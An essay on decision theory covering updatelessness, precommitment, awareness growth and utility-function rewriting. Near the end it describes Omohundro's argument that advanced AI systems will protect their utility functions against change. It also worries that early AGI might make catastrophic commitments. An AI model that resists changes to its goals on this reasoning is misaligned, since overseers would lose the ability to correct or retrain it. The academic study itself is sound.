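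McClennen's "resolute" agent treats a plan it has adopted as settling what it will do later, so it doesn't have to pay a lawyer. Bermúdez (2010) objects that resolute choice is compelling only from a perspective that can't guide action. If we look at the hitchhiker's journey as a whole, we approve of the agent that pays. But once the agent is in town, the journey is over and it has to decide what to do from there.

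Verbeek defends plans with the example of a man called Ulysses, who decides on his way home not to stop at a bar, although he expects to prefer stopping once his friends call out to him. The social theorist Jon Elster would have him take another route, because Elster thinks nobody can choose against their own preference. Verbeek replies that a preference is a judgment about which option is better, and that a person can have reason to distrust that judgment. Ulysses made his decision calmly and is likely to make a mistake at the door of the bar, so he should keep to his plan unless he learns something new. Perhaps he should keep to it even then if he has little time to think.

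This is a good argument for an agent with limited computing power, which can reuse a decision instead of making it again. But it doesn't help the hitchhiker, who has plenty of time to decide in town and correctly thinks that paying will gain it nothing.

Verbeek also accepts that an agent can create a reason just by deciding, which many philosophers find suspicious. In one of his examples, a mother has a single treat for two equally deserving children. She decides that Jane will get it if a coin lands tails and Peter if it lands heads. Once the coin lands tails, fairness gives her a reason to choose Jane that she has only because of her decision. Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, similarly says that decisions have rational authority over later conduct, so a person who acts on one stays in control and isn't at the mercy of some mechanism.

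In an essay on "time-slice rationality", DiGiovanni rejects the demand for consistency over time that lies behind these views. He treats a person at two different times as two decision-makers who share values but have different evidence. The earlier one should bind the later one if it can, but intending something doesn't bind anyone. DiGiovanni compares asking why the hitchhiker doesn't simply pay to asking why the hitchhiker's mother doesn't burn $5 because a frail and harmless driver demands it after the rescue. She values her child's life as much as the child does, but the rescue has already happened.

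DiGiovanni accepts that we often influence our later selves. One of his examples is promising to keep a friend's secret, which works because our conscience will later make us prefer to keep it. He finds it much harder to imagine getting himself to leave $1,000 in a transparent box when he can see that the other box already holds $1 million. He allows that it might be reasonable to convince oneself that updatelessness is rational, but he worries that people who do so overestimate how firmly their intentions bind them, and so accept losses without the benefits of a real commitment.

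The philosophers Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne also blame bad outcomes on an inability to bind oneself. In their example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in units of utility. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. They conclude that her decision theory is not at fault. Meacham replies that an Eve who can bind herself faces a different problem, so her success there does not defend the theory in the original one, especially when other decision rules would let her stop without binding herself.

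In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, Schmied proposes to separate the two questions. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study how to make one's future self depart from them. Nearly everyone agrees it is good to precommit to refusing a blackmailer who would foresee the refusal. Schmied suggests making all such commitments at once, by committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. He thinks people can do this mentally, as when someone tells herself at night to get up early. He says it is an empirical question whether such a commitment would hold when a life is at stake.

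He tests the idea on a case in which a predictor that errs once in 10^24 tries puts a bomb in the left box if it expects the agent to take the right one. Taking the right box is safe but means tedious cleaning. The agent sees a bomb in the left box. Schmied's commitment requires it to take that box and burn to death, because an agent with that policy almost always avoids the cleaning. An agent with a $1,000 penalty for breaking resolutions would take the right box, since it values its life at more than $1,000. The predictor would foresee this, so the agent would have to clean every time. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for limiting what a commitment can require.

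The driver only wants to know whether the agent will pay, so it makes no difference to her who is right about rationality. If the agent reliably keeps its resolutions, she will give it a ride whether we say that it overrides its preferences or that it prefers to keep its word. An agent whose resolutions fail under temptation needs a contract or a new preference.

### Approximating the best policy

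An agent can also try to be updateless using estimates in place of the full policy. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01*, outlines how an agent with limited computing power might do this. In general, the probability of each observation can depend on the agent's entire policy, so a description of the environment takes about

|A|^(|O|^n) · |O|^(n+1)

numbers, where |A| is the number of actions, |O| the number of observations and n the number of steps. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, that is about 4 × 10^311. An updateless agent would need all of this information in its prior before it observed anything.

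Diffractor therefore looks at "locally affine" environments. In these, changing what the agent does in one history has the same effect on the probability of an observation, whatever the agent does in other histories. For example, let p be the chance that a borrower would repay in a good year and q the chance that she would repay in a bad one. If a lender makes a loan with probability 0.2 + 0.3p + 0.4q, the environment is locally affine, because raising q from 0 to 1 adds 40 percentage points whatever p is. If he lends with probability pq, the environment isn't locally affine, because the effect of q depends on p.

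The agent now only has to know how each action in each history affects what happens in every other history. This takes about |A| · |O|^(2n+1) numbers, or 4.2 million in the ten-step example. The description grows exponentially with the number of steps instead of double-exponentially, but at forty steps it still takes about 5 × 10^24 numbers.

Most environments aren't locally affine, but the agent can approximate them by starting from a guess at its own policy and considering small changes to it. If the borrower thinks that p and q are both ½, she can replace pq with ½p + ½q − ¼. This is accurate only near her guess. It gives a 75% chance of a loan if she would always repay, when the true chance is 100%, and an impossible −25% chance if she would never repay.

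The agent needs even fewer numbers if it tracks only how its actions would affect its present expected utility. For example, it may have learned that keeping secrets tends to benefit it, but not which people trust it as a result. This takes about |A| · |O|^n numbers, or roughly 2,000 in the ten-step example. Grouping similar situations together could reduce that to a polynomial number, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to group them. Someone designing a new preference has much the same problem, because she has to decide which situations to treat alike as "broken promises".

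### The Surprise Game

Local affineness doesn't make an agent's choices independent of each other. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster for a reward of 1. It wins if the monster is unprepared and gets nothing otherwise. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The probabilities of the observations are affine in p, but the expected utility is

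0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p²

This is highest at p = 1/4, where it equals 9/16. An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2, and one that always fights gets 0.

An agent could find the optimum by repeatedly adjusting its policy to raise its expected utility. Diffractor suggests a rule that takes less computation. The agent estimates its own policy, calculates once which action would raise expected utility if taken slightly more often, and takes that action. In the Surprise Game, if p is the agent's estimated chance of fighting, the slope of expected utility is 0.5 − 2p. An agent that thinks it has a 10% chance of fighting finds a positive slope and fights, while one that thinks it has a 40% chance finds a negative slope and plays safe. If the agent's beliefs about itself are accurate, they should settle near 25%, and it will fight about a quarter of the time without using a random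 number.

The hitchhiker can use the same rule. Suppose it would pay with probability q and gets a ride with the same probability. If the ride is worth v and the fare is f, its expected utility is q(v − fq), and the slope with respect to q is v − 2fq. With a ride worth $1,000,000 and a fare of $10,000, the slope is positive for every q from 0 to 1, so the hitchhiker always pays. If the ride is worth only $15,000, the slope is zero at q = 0.75, so the hitchhiker does best to pay three times out of four.

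However, the rule only finds a policy that no small change would improve, so in the earlier problem with $10 and $20, it can end up with $10 on both sides of the coin, as UDT1.0 can. Diffractor hopes, plausibly but without proof, that when there are very many histories, small improvements will usually lead to a good policy, as they often do in other large optimization problems.

### Deciding now or later

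The agent's knowledge of its environment changes as it thinks, and the results of its calculations are unplanned observations. It therefore has to choose which decisions to make now and which to leave until it knows more. Let C(a) be the expected utility of committing now to action a, and F(a) the expected utility the agent will assign to a later if it waits. Waiting is at least as good as committing if, for every action a,

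C(a) ≤ E[F(a)]

where E is the agent's present expectation. This follows because, as with the two buttons on the safe, an agent that chooses after learning more can expect to do at least as well as one that has to choose first.

The condition fails in two cases. In the first, someone can see a commitment the agent makes now but can't predict what it will decide later. For example, if the driver can read a contract but can't tell from the hitchhiker's face whether it will pay, the hitchhiker should sign at once. In the second, the agent expects its later estimates to be wrong. If the hitchhiker knows that in town it will ignore the connection between paying and getting a ride, it shouldn't leave the decision until then.

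UDT1.01 combines estimates made at different times. The agent uses its present beliefs to estimate the ordinary consequences of an action. It estimates effects on its own past, such as whether the driver stopped, using the beliefs it held while waiting for her to decide. It estimates effects in other branches, such as what happens if a coin lands heads, using the beliefs it held just before it learned how the coin had landed. A further term corrects for cases where an early commitment has effects of its own that the later self would overlook.

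These terms are added together, so an agent can break a commitment if enough is at stake. Suppose the hitchhiker reaches town and finds that it needs its last $10,000 to stop an epidemic. A UDT1.01 agent would weigh the expected deaths against the value its earlier self saw in being an agent that pays, and might keep the money. An agent with a fixed penalty would weigh the deaths against the penalty it chose in the desert.

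### Outgrowing early commitments

An updateless agent risks following plans it made when it knew very little. Diffractor uses "influence measures" to check how often this would happen. The influence of one history on another is how much changing the action in the first changes the probability of what happens in the second. If an agent is 3 percentage points more likely to get its first loan when it would repay in a recession, its action in a recession has an influence of 0.03 on the start of the tree.

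The agent can compare this with the probability of a recession. If that probability is 20%, the agent should mostly do whatever turns out best in the recession. If it is 1%, the effect on the first loan matters more, and the early commitment determines the later choice. This is only a rough guide, because it ignores the stakes in each place and the effects on other histories.

For the long run, Diffractor proposes a requirement that an environment or a design could satisfy. Let h_i be the agent's history after i observations, μ(h_i) the prior probability of reaching it, and m_b(h_i) the influence of the agent's action there on what follows some early history b. The requirement is that

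lim sup (1/n) Σ m_b(h_i) / μ(h_i) = 0

as n grows, for every early history b and every endless sequence of observations. The agent would then follow its early commitments in a smaller and smaller share of its decisions.

Some environments can never meet the requirement. Suppose part of an agent's prior describes a being that rewards one exact policy and punishes any departure from it. Every action then has a large influence on the start of the tree, and no later observation can change this, because the agent doesn't update that part of its prior. Strongly locally affine environments, where the formula gives a genuine probability for every policy, exclude such cases. With two possible observations, all the influences on one history add up to at most 1, since otherwise some policy would push a probability above 1 or below 0. So at most 33 histories can each have an influence of 0.03 on the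 first loan. Even then, an agent that reaches a history it thought very improbable might keep following its early plan forever.

Diffractor reports that he didn't quite succeed in turning updateless decision theory into an algorithm, and that he is still somewhat confused about when an agent should defer to its past self. He planned to get beliefs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them over time, but he hadn't managed to connect one to UDT1.01. The series page lists the first five of ten planned posts, and the algorithm is due in the eighth.

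### When to rewrite

| Approach | Work for the hitchhiker | New cases | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted precommitment | Compare two policies, then arrange a penalty | Only the kind of situation it names | Ends when the driver has her money |
| General resolution | Compare two strategies on arrival | All, but each needs a new calculation | The agent can change its mind |
| Approximate updatelessness | Estimate on arrival how paying affects the chance of a ride | All those it can estimate | Gives way when enough is at stake |
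| Utility rewriting | Find and check a penalty in advance | Those that fit its description | The modified agent may not want to |

Ease of reversal can be a disadvantage. A driver has little reason to trust a hitchhiker's resolution to pay if the hitchhiker could drop it on reaching town. A contract works better because it is hard to escape until the debt is paid, and then it ends. An agent that faces a few situations it can foresee and has a way to bind itself should use contracts and leave its preferences alone.

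Rewriting the utility function becomes worthwhile when the situations are too many or too varied to list but share a feature the agent can easily recognize, such as an unpaid debt. A general resolution would also cover these situations and be easier to adopt, so an agent that keeps its resolutions should prefer one, provided the best strategy is easy to find. The agent could also revise the resolution when it conceives of new possibilities, an approach known as open-minded updatelessness. The case for rewriting is stronger for someone like DiGiovanni, who expects to follow his conscience where he wouldn't follow through on a mere intention.

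Approximate updatelessness is more flexible than a fixed preference, but it depends on estimates that others may find hard to predict. Suppose the ride is worth $15,000, so that the threshold for paying is a driver accuracy of 75%, and the hitchhiker's estimate of that accuracy could be anywhere between 65% and 85%. The hitchhiker will then pay only sometimes, and the driver can't tell when unless she can predict its estimate. She has much less to work out if the hitchhiker simply dislikes leaving debts unpaid.

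A rewrite also has to come early enough for others to notice it. A person has good reason to develop a dislike of defaulting on debts if she will borrow from many people over her life, mostly without a contract, and if she often breaks her resolutions but is easy to read. If her only debt is a mortgage, she can rely on her contract with the bank instead.

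## What a fixed utility function does in unforeseen circumstances

A mortgage contract ends when the borrower has paid the bank, but a dislike of defaulting on debts stays with her, so it will also affect what she does in situations she had not imagined when she acquired it. Even if the change was sensible given everything she knew at the time, it may lead her to do something very harmful years later.

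### Paying an impostor

Suppose an agent gives itself a penalty of $10,001 for refusing any predictor who asks for money. It makes the penalty this large so that it will also pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. Over the next few years it faces counterfactual mugging twenty times. The expected gain from each game, calculated in advance, is $45, so the agent can expect to gain $900 in total.

Then a man tells the agent that he is a predictor, that he tossed a coin and that it landed tails. He demands $5,000. He is lying about all of this, but it has never occurred to the agent that someone might falsely claim to be a predictor. Refusing would cost $10,001 according to its modified utility function, so it pays. If its luck with the coins was average, it is now $4,100 worse off than if it had left its utility function alone. Even if it starts to doubt the man at the last moment, it will pay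 as long as it thinks he is at least 50% likely to be genuine, because half of $10,001 is more than $5,000.

If q is the chance that the agent will meet such a man once, the change is worth

$900 − $5,000q

This is negative when q is above 18%. An agent that has thought of impostors knows that it is uncertain about q, so it can estimate q and use the formula. If it puts the chance at 10%, the change is worth $400 and it should go ahead. If it puts the chance at 30%, the change loses $600 on average and it should look for a narrower penalty.

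### Possibilities the agent hasn't thought of

The agent that paid the impostor couldn't use the formula because it had no value for q. Impostors weren't among the possibilities to which it gave probabilities, so it hadn't judged them impossible or very rare. Philosophers and economists call this unawareness. An agent's awareness grows when it conceives of a possibility that was missing from its prior, whereas in ordinary learning it finds out which of the possibilities it already had in mind is true.

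Steele and Stefánsson distinguish two forms of awareness growth in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Suppose you are going to the cinema and expect the film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If it occurs to you that the film could be a drama, you have added a possibility, which they call expansion. If it occurs to you that the language could be easy or difficult to follow, you have divided each of your old possibilities in two, which they call refinement.

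An agent can't plan for a specific gap in its awareness. Pettigrew (2022) points out in *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?* that an agent's awareness grows as soon as it considers how its awareness might grow. An agent that asks what it would do if it met an impostor has already thought of impostors. The agent also can't calculate the expected utility of a general plan for such discoveries, because the possible worlds it has opinions about don't specify what it will come to think of.

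The agent can still suspect that it has missed something, and it might reserve a 5% probability for "something I haven't thought of". But it would also have to know how well its new penalty would work in that case. If the loss could be anything from $5 to $5,000,000, the case adds between 25 cents and $250,000 to the expected loss.

Experience may help someone estimate how much unforeseen circumstances will cost her. If she has made forty firm commitments and regretted two of them for reasons she hadn't foreseen, losing an average of $3,000 on those two, she might expect a new commitment to lose her about $150 this way. But this estimate is based only on surprises she has already had, and a single much larger one could outweigh them all.

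### A driver who never swerves

In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) study what an updateless agent should do when its awareness grows. Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can either swerve or drive straight on ("dare"). In their version, one driver is a predictor who moves first and knows exactly how the other, Alice, will respond. If he swerves and Alice dares, she loses nothing. If he dares and she swerves, she loses 1. If both dare, they crash and she loses 10.

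An ordinary predictor dares if he expects Alice to swerve in response, and swerves if he expects her to dare whatever he does. An updateful Alice would swerve on seeing him dare, since losing 1 is better than losing 10. He knows this, so he dares and she loses 1. An updateless Alice plans to dare whatever he does, so he swerves and she loses nothing.

Now suppose there are also opponents who dare regardless of what they expect Alice to do. Macé and colleagues call them "crazy", though such a driver might have reasons that Alice doesn't know about. If p is the prior probability that she is facing one, always daring has an expected utility of −10p. If she plans to swerve when her opponent dares, both kinds of opponent will dare and she will lose 1 for certain. Swerving is therefore the better plan when p is above 1/10.

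If Alice knows about both kinds of opponent from the start, she only has to estimate p. In the harder version of the game, she has never thought of drivers who always dare. She plans to dare, certain that her opponent will swerve. When he dares instead, it occurs to her that some drivers may never swerve.

If Alice is closed-minded, she ignores the new possibility and keeps to her plan. An ordinary predictor never dares against a closed-minded Alice, so if her opponent dares, it must be one who always dares, and she crashes.

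If Alice is open-minded, she asks what prior she should have had, given the possibilities she now knows about, and follows the plan that is best under that prior. If she thinks she should have given the two kinds of opponent equal probability, she swerves. If she thinks she should have given drivers who always dare a probability of 1/50, always daring was worth −0.2 and swerving −1, so she dares and crashes. She revises her prior because she has thought of a new kind of driver, but she doesn't update it on the fact that her opponent has just dared, whereas an updateful Alice would do so and swerve whatever her prior was.

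| Alice's response when her opponent dares | Utility against an ordinary predictor | Utility against a driver who always dares | Average if equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare (closed-minded) | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve (open-minded, p = 1/2) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The table also shows the disadvantage of being open-minded. Suppose an ordinary predictor knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of drivers who always dare. The predictor will then dare in order to make her think of them. Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if some opponent does best by making it aware of something new, and the agent then does worse against that opponent than it would have under its old plan.

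In this game, Alice can't both follow the ex ante optimal plan and be unexploitable. The only unexploitable plan is always to dare. If the two kinds of opponent are equally likely, that plan gives her −5 on average, when she could get −1. Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its plans except where doing so would make it exploitable. In Chicken, this agent crashes into every driver who always dares. They think this agent puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and prefer the open-minded agent even though it is sometimes exploited.

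I find this choice convincing in Chicken because Alice loses nothing by discovering this late. If she had known about both kinds of opponent from the start and thought them equally likely, she would have planned to swerve, and ordinary predictors would still have dared against her.

Open-mindedness gives other people a reason to behave strangely. Someone who makes a threat that nobody has thought of before may cause his victim to include people like him in her prior, and she may give in as a result. How well this works depends on the probability she thinks she should have given such people. With a probability of 1/50, for example, Alice would have dared.

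### A penalty for swerving

Macé and colleagues don't discuss changes to the utility function, but we can use their game to see what such a change would do. When her opponent has dared, an updateful Alice gets −1 from swerving and −10 from crashing, so she swerves. To make herself dare, she needs a penalty of more than 9 for swerving in that situation. With a penalty of 9.5, swerving is worth −10.5, so she crashes.

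By her original utility function, the penalty gains her 1 against an ordinary predictor, who now swerves, and loses her 9 against a driver who always dares. On average it is worth

(1 − p) · 1 − p · 9 = 1 − 10p

so she benefits if p is below 1/10, as she did from a plan of always daring. If she adopts the penalty before she has thought of drivers who never swerve, and they turn out to be 40% of her opponents, it costs her an average of 3 per game.

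Alice now behaves like a closed-minded agent, but for a different reason. A closed-minded agent would act as if drivers who always dare didn't exist. Alice is still updateful, so when her opponent dares, she fully considers that he may never swerve. She expects to crash, but the penalty makes her prefer that to swerving. More information about him wouldn't help, because her beliefs aren't the problem. She may not want to remove the penalty either, since she now judges that choice by her modified utility function.

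### Racing to commit

An agent that commits early is more likely to have overlooked something important, and it may be under pressure to do so. Macé and colleagues quote an earlier post on "commitment races". In a game of Chicken, the first player to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, because the other then has to swerve. Each player therefore has a motive to commit before thinking carefully.

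Suppose there is a chance q that Alice's rival has already thrown out his steering wheel. If she throws out hers, she loses 10 if he has already done so and nothing otherwise. Suppose also that if she waits, he will certainly commit and she will lose 1. She should then commit at once if q is below 1/10. This is the same threshold as before, because a driver with no steering wheel always dares. If her rival reasons the same way at the same moment, they crash.

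Looking first would prevent the crash, but anyone can beat a driver known to look first by committing before she looks. Thinking too long about what her rival will do has the same drawback.

Macé and colleagues worry mainly that early artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, might make catastrophic commitments under this sort of pressure. For example, it might commit to a negotiating position without having thought of the ideas of fairness that others could bring to the negotiation. Any agent in a commitment race that binds itself by changing its utility function is also likely to skip checking the change for side effects, because checking takes time, even though it might have revealed the impostor.

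### Reasons to become closed-minded

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded, giving up its ability to revise its plans, only if at least one of three conditions holds.

Staying open-minded takes more computation, because an agent has to set a new prior and search for the best policy again whenever its awareness grows. With two actions, two possible observations and four steps, an agent has 15 histories and 32,768 policies to consider. If it then thinks of one more possible observation, there are 40 histories and about 1.1 trillion policies. It can leave out policies that conflict with what it has already done, but a great many remain if it makes the discovery early.

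Another possible reason is that the agent expects open-mindedness to lead it to beliefs or preferences it doesn't endorse now. For example, a man may suspect that if he keeps reconsidering his promise to stop gambling, he will eventually think of a bad argument for breaking it and believe it.

The remaining condition is that others treat open-minded and closed-minded agents differently. A simple fixed plan may be easier for others to predict, which would make it a more effective commitment.

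All three could also be reasons for an agent to rewrite its utility function, but none is enough by itself. An agent that saves $200 worth of thought by becoming closed-minded is worse off overall if it then pays an impostor $5,000.

### Setting a new prior

Open-mindedness requires the agent to work out what prior it should have had, and there is no agreed way of doing this. The best-known proposal is reverse Bayesianism, a rule named by the economists Karni and Vierø in 2013. As Steele and Stefánsson state it, if A and B are basic propositions that the agent was already aware of and that can't both be true, the ratio of their probabilities should stay the same when its awareness grows:

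P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

Here P is the old prior and P⁺ is the new one. If you thought a film was twice as likely to be German as French before it occurred to you that it could be a drama, you should still think so afterwards.

The rule wouldn't determine whether Alice should swerve. If she had thought cautious drivers were four times as common as bold ones, it would require her to keep that ratio, but it wouldn't fix the probability she gives to drivers who never swerve. She could choose 1% or 60%.

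Steele and Stefánsson argue that rational people sometimes break the rule. Suppose a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and aren't just good friends. Then someone suggests a possibility he hadn't considered, that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He now has reason to think an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, so the ratio of the two probabilities changes.

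One could defend the rule by saying that the man first becomes aware of the party and keeps his ratios, and then learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing happens between these two steps that could explain the second. They conclude that no general rule can separate the beliefs that awareness growth should affect from those it shouldn't.

Pettigrew agrees that reverse Bayesianism is wrong, and reports a counterexample from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying at your friend Bob's flat and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Bob is the only tenant you have thought of, so "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing" both have a probability of 1/2. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. Reverse Bayesianism requires both propositions to stay as likely as "the landlord is singing",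 and therefore as likely as each other, so the probability that another tenant is singing has to be zero.

In an example of Pettigrew's, someone thinks that Jan is equally likely to be a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, and then learns that there are two kinds of liberal. With no other information, this person might reasonably give each of the four positions a probability of 1/4, which makes "liberal" twice as likely as "conservative". Pettigrew also finds that the standard arguments for how to respond to evidence lead to different conclusions when applied to awareness growth. Some place no constraint on the new probabilities, while one version would require the agent to keep all its old ones. He concludes that rationality constrains our response to awareness growth much less than our response to evidence.

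This freedom can change what Alice does. If she divides her probability equally between ordinary predictors and drivers who always dare, she gives drivers who always dare 1/2 and swerves. If she has learned to distinguish ten kinds of ordinary predictor and gives all eleven kinds of driver equal probability, drivers who always dare get 1/11, which is just below the threshold, and she crashes into them.

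Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent could have principles for setting a prior over any set of possibilities, and reapply them whenever the set grows. For example, Alice might consider how evolution shapes the drivers she could meet. Macé and colleagues concede that a complete procedure would often take too much computation. A penalty for swerving would spare Alice this work, but she would then crash even if a more careful prior would have led her to swerve.

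### What not updating costs

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, argues that every agent has to trade off the benefits of learning against those of commitment. In a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of π, with $100 to pay and $1,000 to win, the agent benefits if its decision doesn't depend on the digit. But knowing the digit may be useful for other purposes, many of which the agent can't predict.

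An updateless agent can learn the digit and still act as it would have wanted to act before learning it. But its prior then has to determine which of its decisions should depend on the digit, and the prior may be wrong about this. The agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything and then choosing what to use, because that choice would depend on what it had learned.

Soto acknowledges that an agent could get both benefits if it knew exactly when each kind of behaviour would be useful. Suppose the agent will also enter a quiz with a $200 prize for knowing whether the digit is even. It could commit to using the digit in the quiz and ignoring it when dealing with the predictor. But an agent is usually unaware of many of the situations it will face.

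Suppose the agent adds a penalty of $101 to its utility function for refusing this predictor, and then calculates the digit. It wins the $200 in the quiz and still pays if the predictor asks. An agent that had committed to ignoring the digit everywhere would have to guess in the quiz and could expect only $100. The agent with the penalty remains updateful about everything else, so it can also use the digit in situations it never imagined. It gives up the value of information only where the penalty changes its choice.

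Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024) argues that an agent that never changes its prior will, in some cases, never learn what it needs to know.

In one of Demski's examples, a predictor tosses a coin once and then visits an agent every week. The coin landed tails, so the predictor asks for $100 each time. If it had landed heads, he would have paid the agent $10,000 each week that he predicted the agent would have paid him on tails. An updateless agent that thinks paying is right in the first week will keep paying forever, because its prior still assigns heads a probability of 1/2. After ten years it has paid $52,000. Demski suspects that many people who would gladly pay at first would feel like fools by the hundredth week.

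An agent with a $101 penalty for refusing also pays forever, unless the penalty lapses. It would have trouble detecting an impostor, because an impostor and a genuine predictor whose coin had landed tails would both ask for $100 every week and never pay anything.

In another example, the agent initially assigns a 50% chance to being in a world of lizards who reward agents for updateful behaviour elsewhere. It lives on Earth, where it meets the predictor from counterfactual mugging. Suppose he asks for $100 on tails and pays $10,000 on heads, and the lizards would give $20,000 to an agent that refuses him. By the agent's prior, paying him is worth $2,475 (half of $4,950), while refusing is worth $10,000 (half of $20,000). The agent therefore refuses, even if it has never seen a lizard in its life.

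Other agents can also start with strange beliefs. A man might avoid apples all his life because he expects a reward for it after death. But an updateful agent can at least dismiss the lizards once it knows it is on Earth, whereas an updateless agent can't. The updateless agent also needs a prior that includes many strange worlds to recognize the one it is in.

Demski considers a requirement he calls eventual learning. Let P_n be the prior after the agent has updated on its first n observations. The requirement is that the agent always acts as an updateless agent with prior P_n would, where n may lag behind the number of observations it has made but grows without limit. If n lags by a year's worth of observations, the agent pays the weekly predictor for a year after learning how the coin landed and then stops. Demski uses the requirement mainly to show how updateless agents can fail to learn,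 and he doesn't insist that rationality demands it.

Demski also suggests treating the choice as a bargain between the agent's possible selves. Suppose the agent has $500 and the predictor will come five times. A policy of paying k times leaves the agent with $500 − $100k on tails and $500 + $10,000k on heads. One standard model of a fair bargain maximizes the product of what the two sides get. That product is 4.2 million for paying once, 6.15 million for paying twice, 6.1 million for paying three times and zero for paying every time, so the agent pays twice and then refuses. Demski admits this is only a sketch.

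One objection is that an agent's prior is its best description of the world, so it has no reason to abandon a policy that is best under that prior. Demski answers that real agents are still working out which prior they endorse. If designers had narrowed the right prior for an AI system to two candidates, and acting on the wrong one could be disastrous, they would want the system to find out which was right instead of giving both equal weight forever.

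A critic could also say that any agent that updates will want to make itself more updateless. Demski replied in 2024 that he knew of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged. In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketched some basic results of this kind for several versions of updateless decision theory. Even with such results, an agent still needs a good prior, since it can be content with its decision theory and refuse to pay because of the lizards.

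### New means and new stakes

An agent with a modified utility function sometimes handles a surprise better than one with a fixed policy. Macé and colleagues note that a closed-minded plan may not make sense after awareness growth, for example if the agent discovers a rule that makes the planned action impossible. Suppose the hitchhiker's policy is to hand the driver $10,000 in banknotes, and the town turns out to have abolished cash. The policy doesn't specify what to do next, but a hitchhiker that dislikes leaving debts unpaid will look for another way to pay, such as a bank transfer.

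Macé and colleagues suggest that an agent whose plan no longer works could follow the available policy closest to that plan. The agent would need a measure of closeness, and a utility function can provide one by ranking the new options by how well they achieve the original plan's purpose.

Pettigrew observes that an agent can be disposed to respond to a stimulus it has never conceived of. A dislike of unpaid debts is such a disposition, so it can apply to a form of payment the agent has never heard of. A policy stated in equally general terms can also apply to it.

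An agent will also accept a penalty when enough is at stake, as with the bomb in the left box, even if it never foresaw such stakes. Suppose Alice discovers a child asleep on the back seat, so that a crash would be worth −50 to her instead of −10. With her penalty of 9.5, swerving is worth −10.5, so she swerves. With a fixed policy of always daring, she would crash. But an ordinary predictor who knows about the child will dare against her.

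But planning towards a goal can also make an unforeseen event more expensive. Suppose a woman borrows $50 from an acquaintance, who then disappears. If her policy is to post the money to his last address, the letter comes back and she loses only the price of a stamp. If her utility function instead includes a penalty of $10,001 for leaving a debt unpaid, she will hire a detective for $3,000 to find him. She was thinking of lenders who could be found when she adopted the penalty.

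A preference has no advantage over a policy when the surprise concerns the value of the commitment. Someone posing as a predictor can collect $5,000 as easily from an agent that hates refusing predictors as from one whose policy is to pay them. To refuse, either agent would have to ask again whether its commitment was worth keeping, which it had hoped not to do.

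## Why a rewrite is hard to reverse

The woman who hires a detective for $3,000 to repay a $50 debt would be better off, by her original utility function, without her dislike of unpaid debts. Suppose that before she calls the detective, a hypnotist offers to remove the dislike for free. She knows that she would then leave her acquaintance unpaid. She judged acquiring the dislike by her original utility function, but she judges the hypnotist's offer by her current one, which includes the dislike.

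| | Keep the dislike and repay him | Lose the dislike and leave him unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Original utility function | −$3,050 | $0 |
| Modified utility function | −$3,050 | −$10,001 |

The treatment would gain her $3,050 by her original function but lose her $6,951 by the modified one, so she turns it down. She may do this even if she understands the whole table and remembers that she acquired the dislike to win over lenders she will never deal with again. Knowing why she acquired it gives her no reason to want to lose it. A modified utility function is entrenched when it persists like this after the reasons for adopting it have gone.

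She would accept the treatment if someone paid her more than $6,951 to have it. She would also have no objection if she expected never to owe anything again, because losing the dislike would then not change what she did, but she would also gain almost nothing from losing it.

### Protecting one's goals

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that persist unless someone deliberately counteracts them. One of these is to protect their utility functions. He explains why in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) with the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning books, it would spend its future working against what it now wants. The agent foresees this, so it protects its utility function from being changed.

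Omohundro allows three exceptions to the general argument that an agent will protect its utility function. They arise because the function is physically stored and is therefore part of the world. An agent might want the stored function itself to take a certain form. It might delete parts it never expects to use, if storing them uses a lot of resources. Or it might add a taste for retribution, even at a loss to itself, and reveal the change to deter a possible attacker. This third exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, is a case of utility rewriting. But once the agent has the taste for retribution, the same argument implies that it will protect that too.

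Hibbard (2012) puts the argument into mathematical form in *Model-based Utility Functions*. His agent assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each history of its interactions with the environment, gives less weight to later steps, and picks the action with the highest expected total. It scores every future step by its present utility function. A successor with different aims can do no better by that function than one that maximizes it, so the agent gains nothing by changing its aims. Hibbard proves that, under some usual assumptions, agents will not choose to modify their utility functions.

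According to *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Hibbard's proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves the utility function unchanged. Another policy that the agent considers just as good might change it.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues study agents that choose, at every step, both an action in the world and the utility function they will have at the next step. The agents all add up expected utility over future steps, discounted by a factor γ for each step of delay. They differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in whether they expect a change of utility function to affect their later actions.

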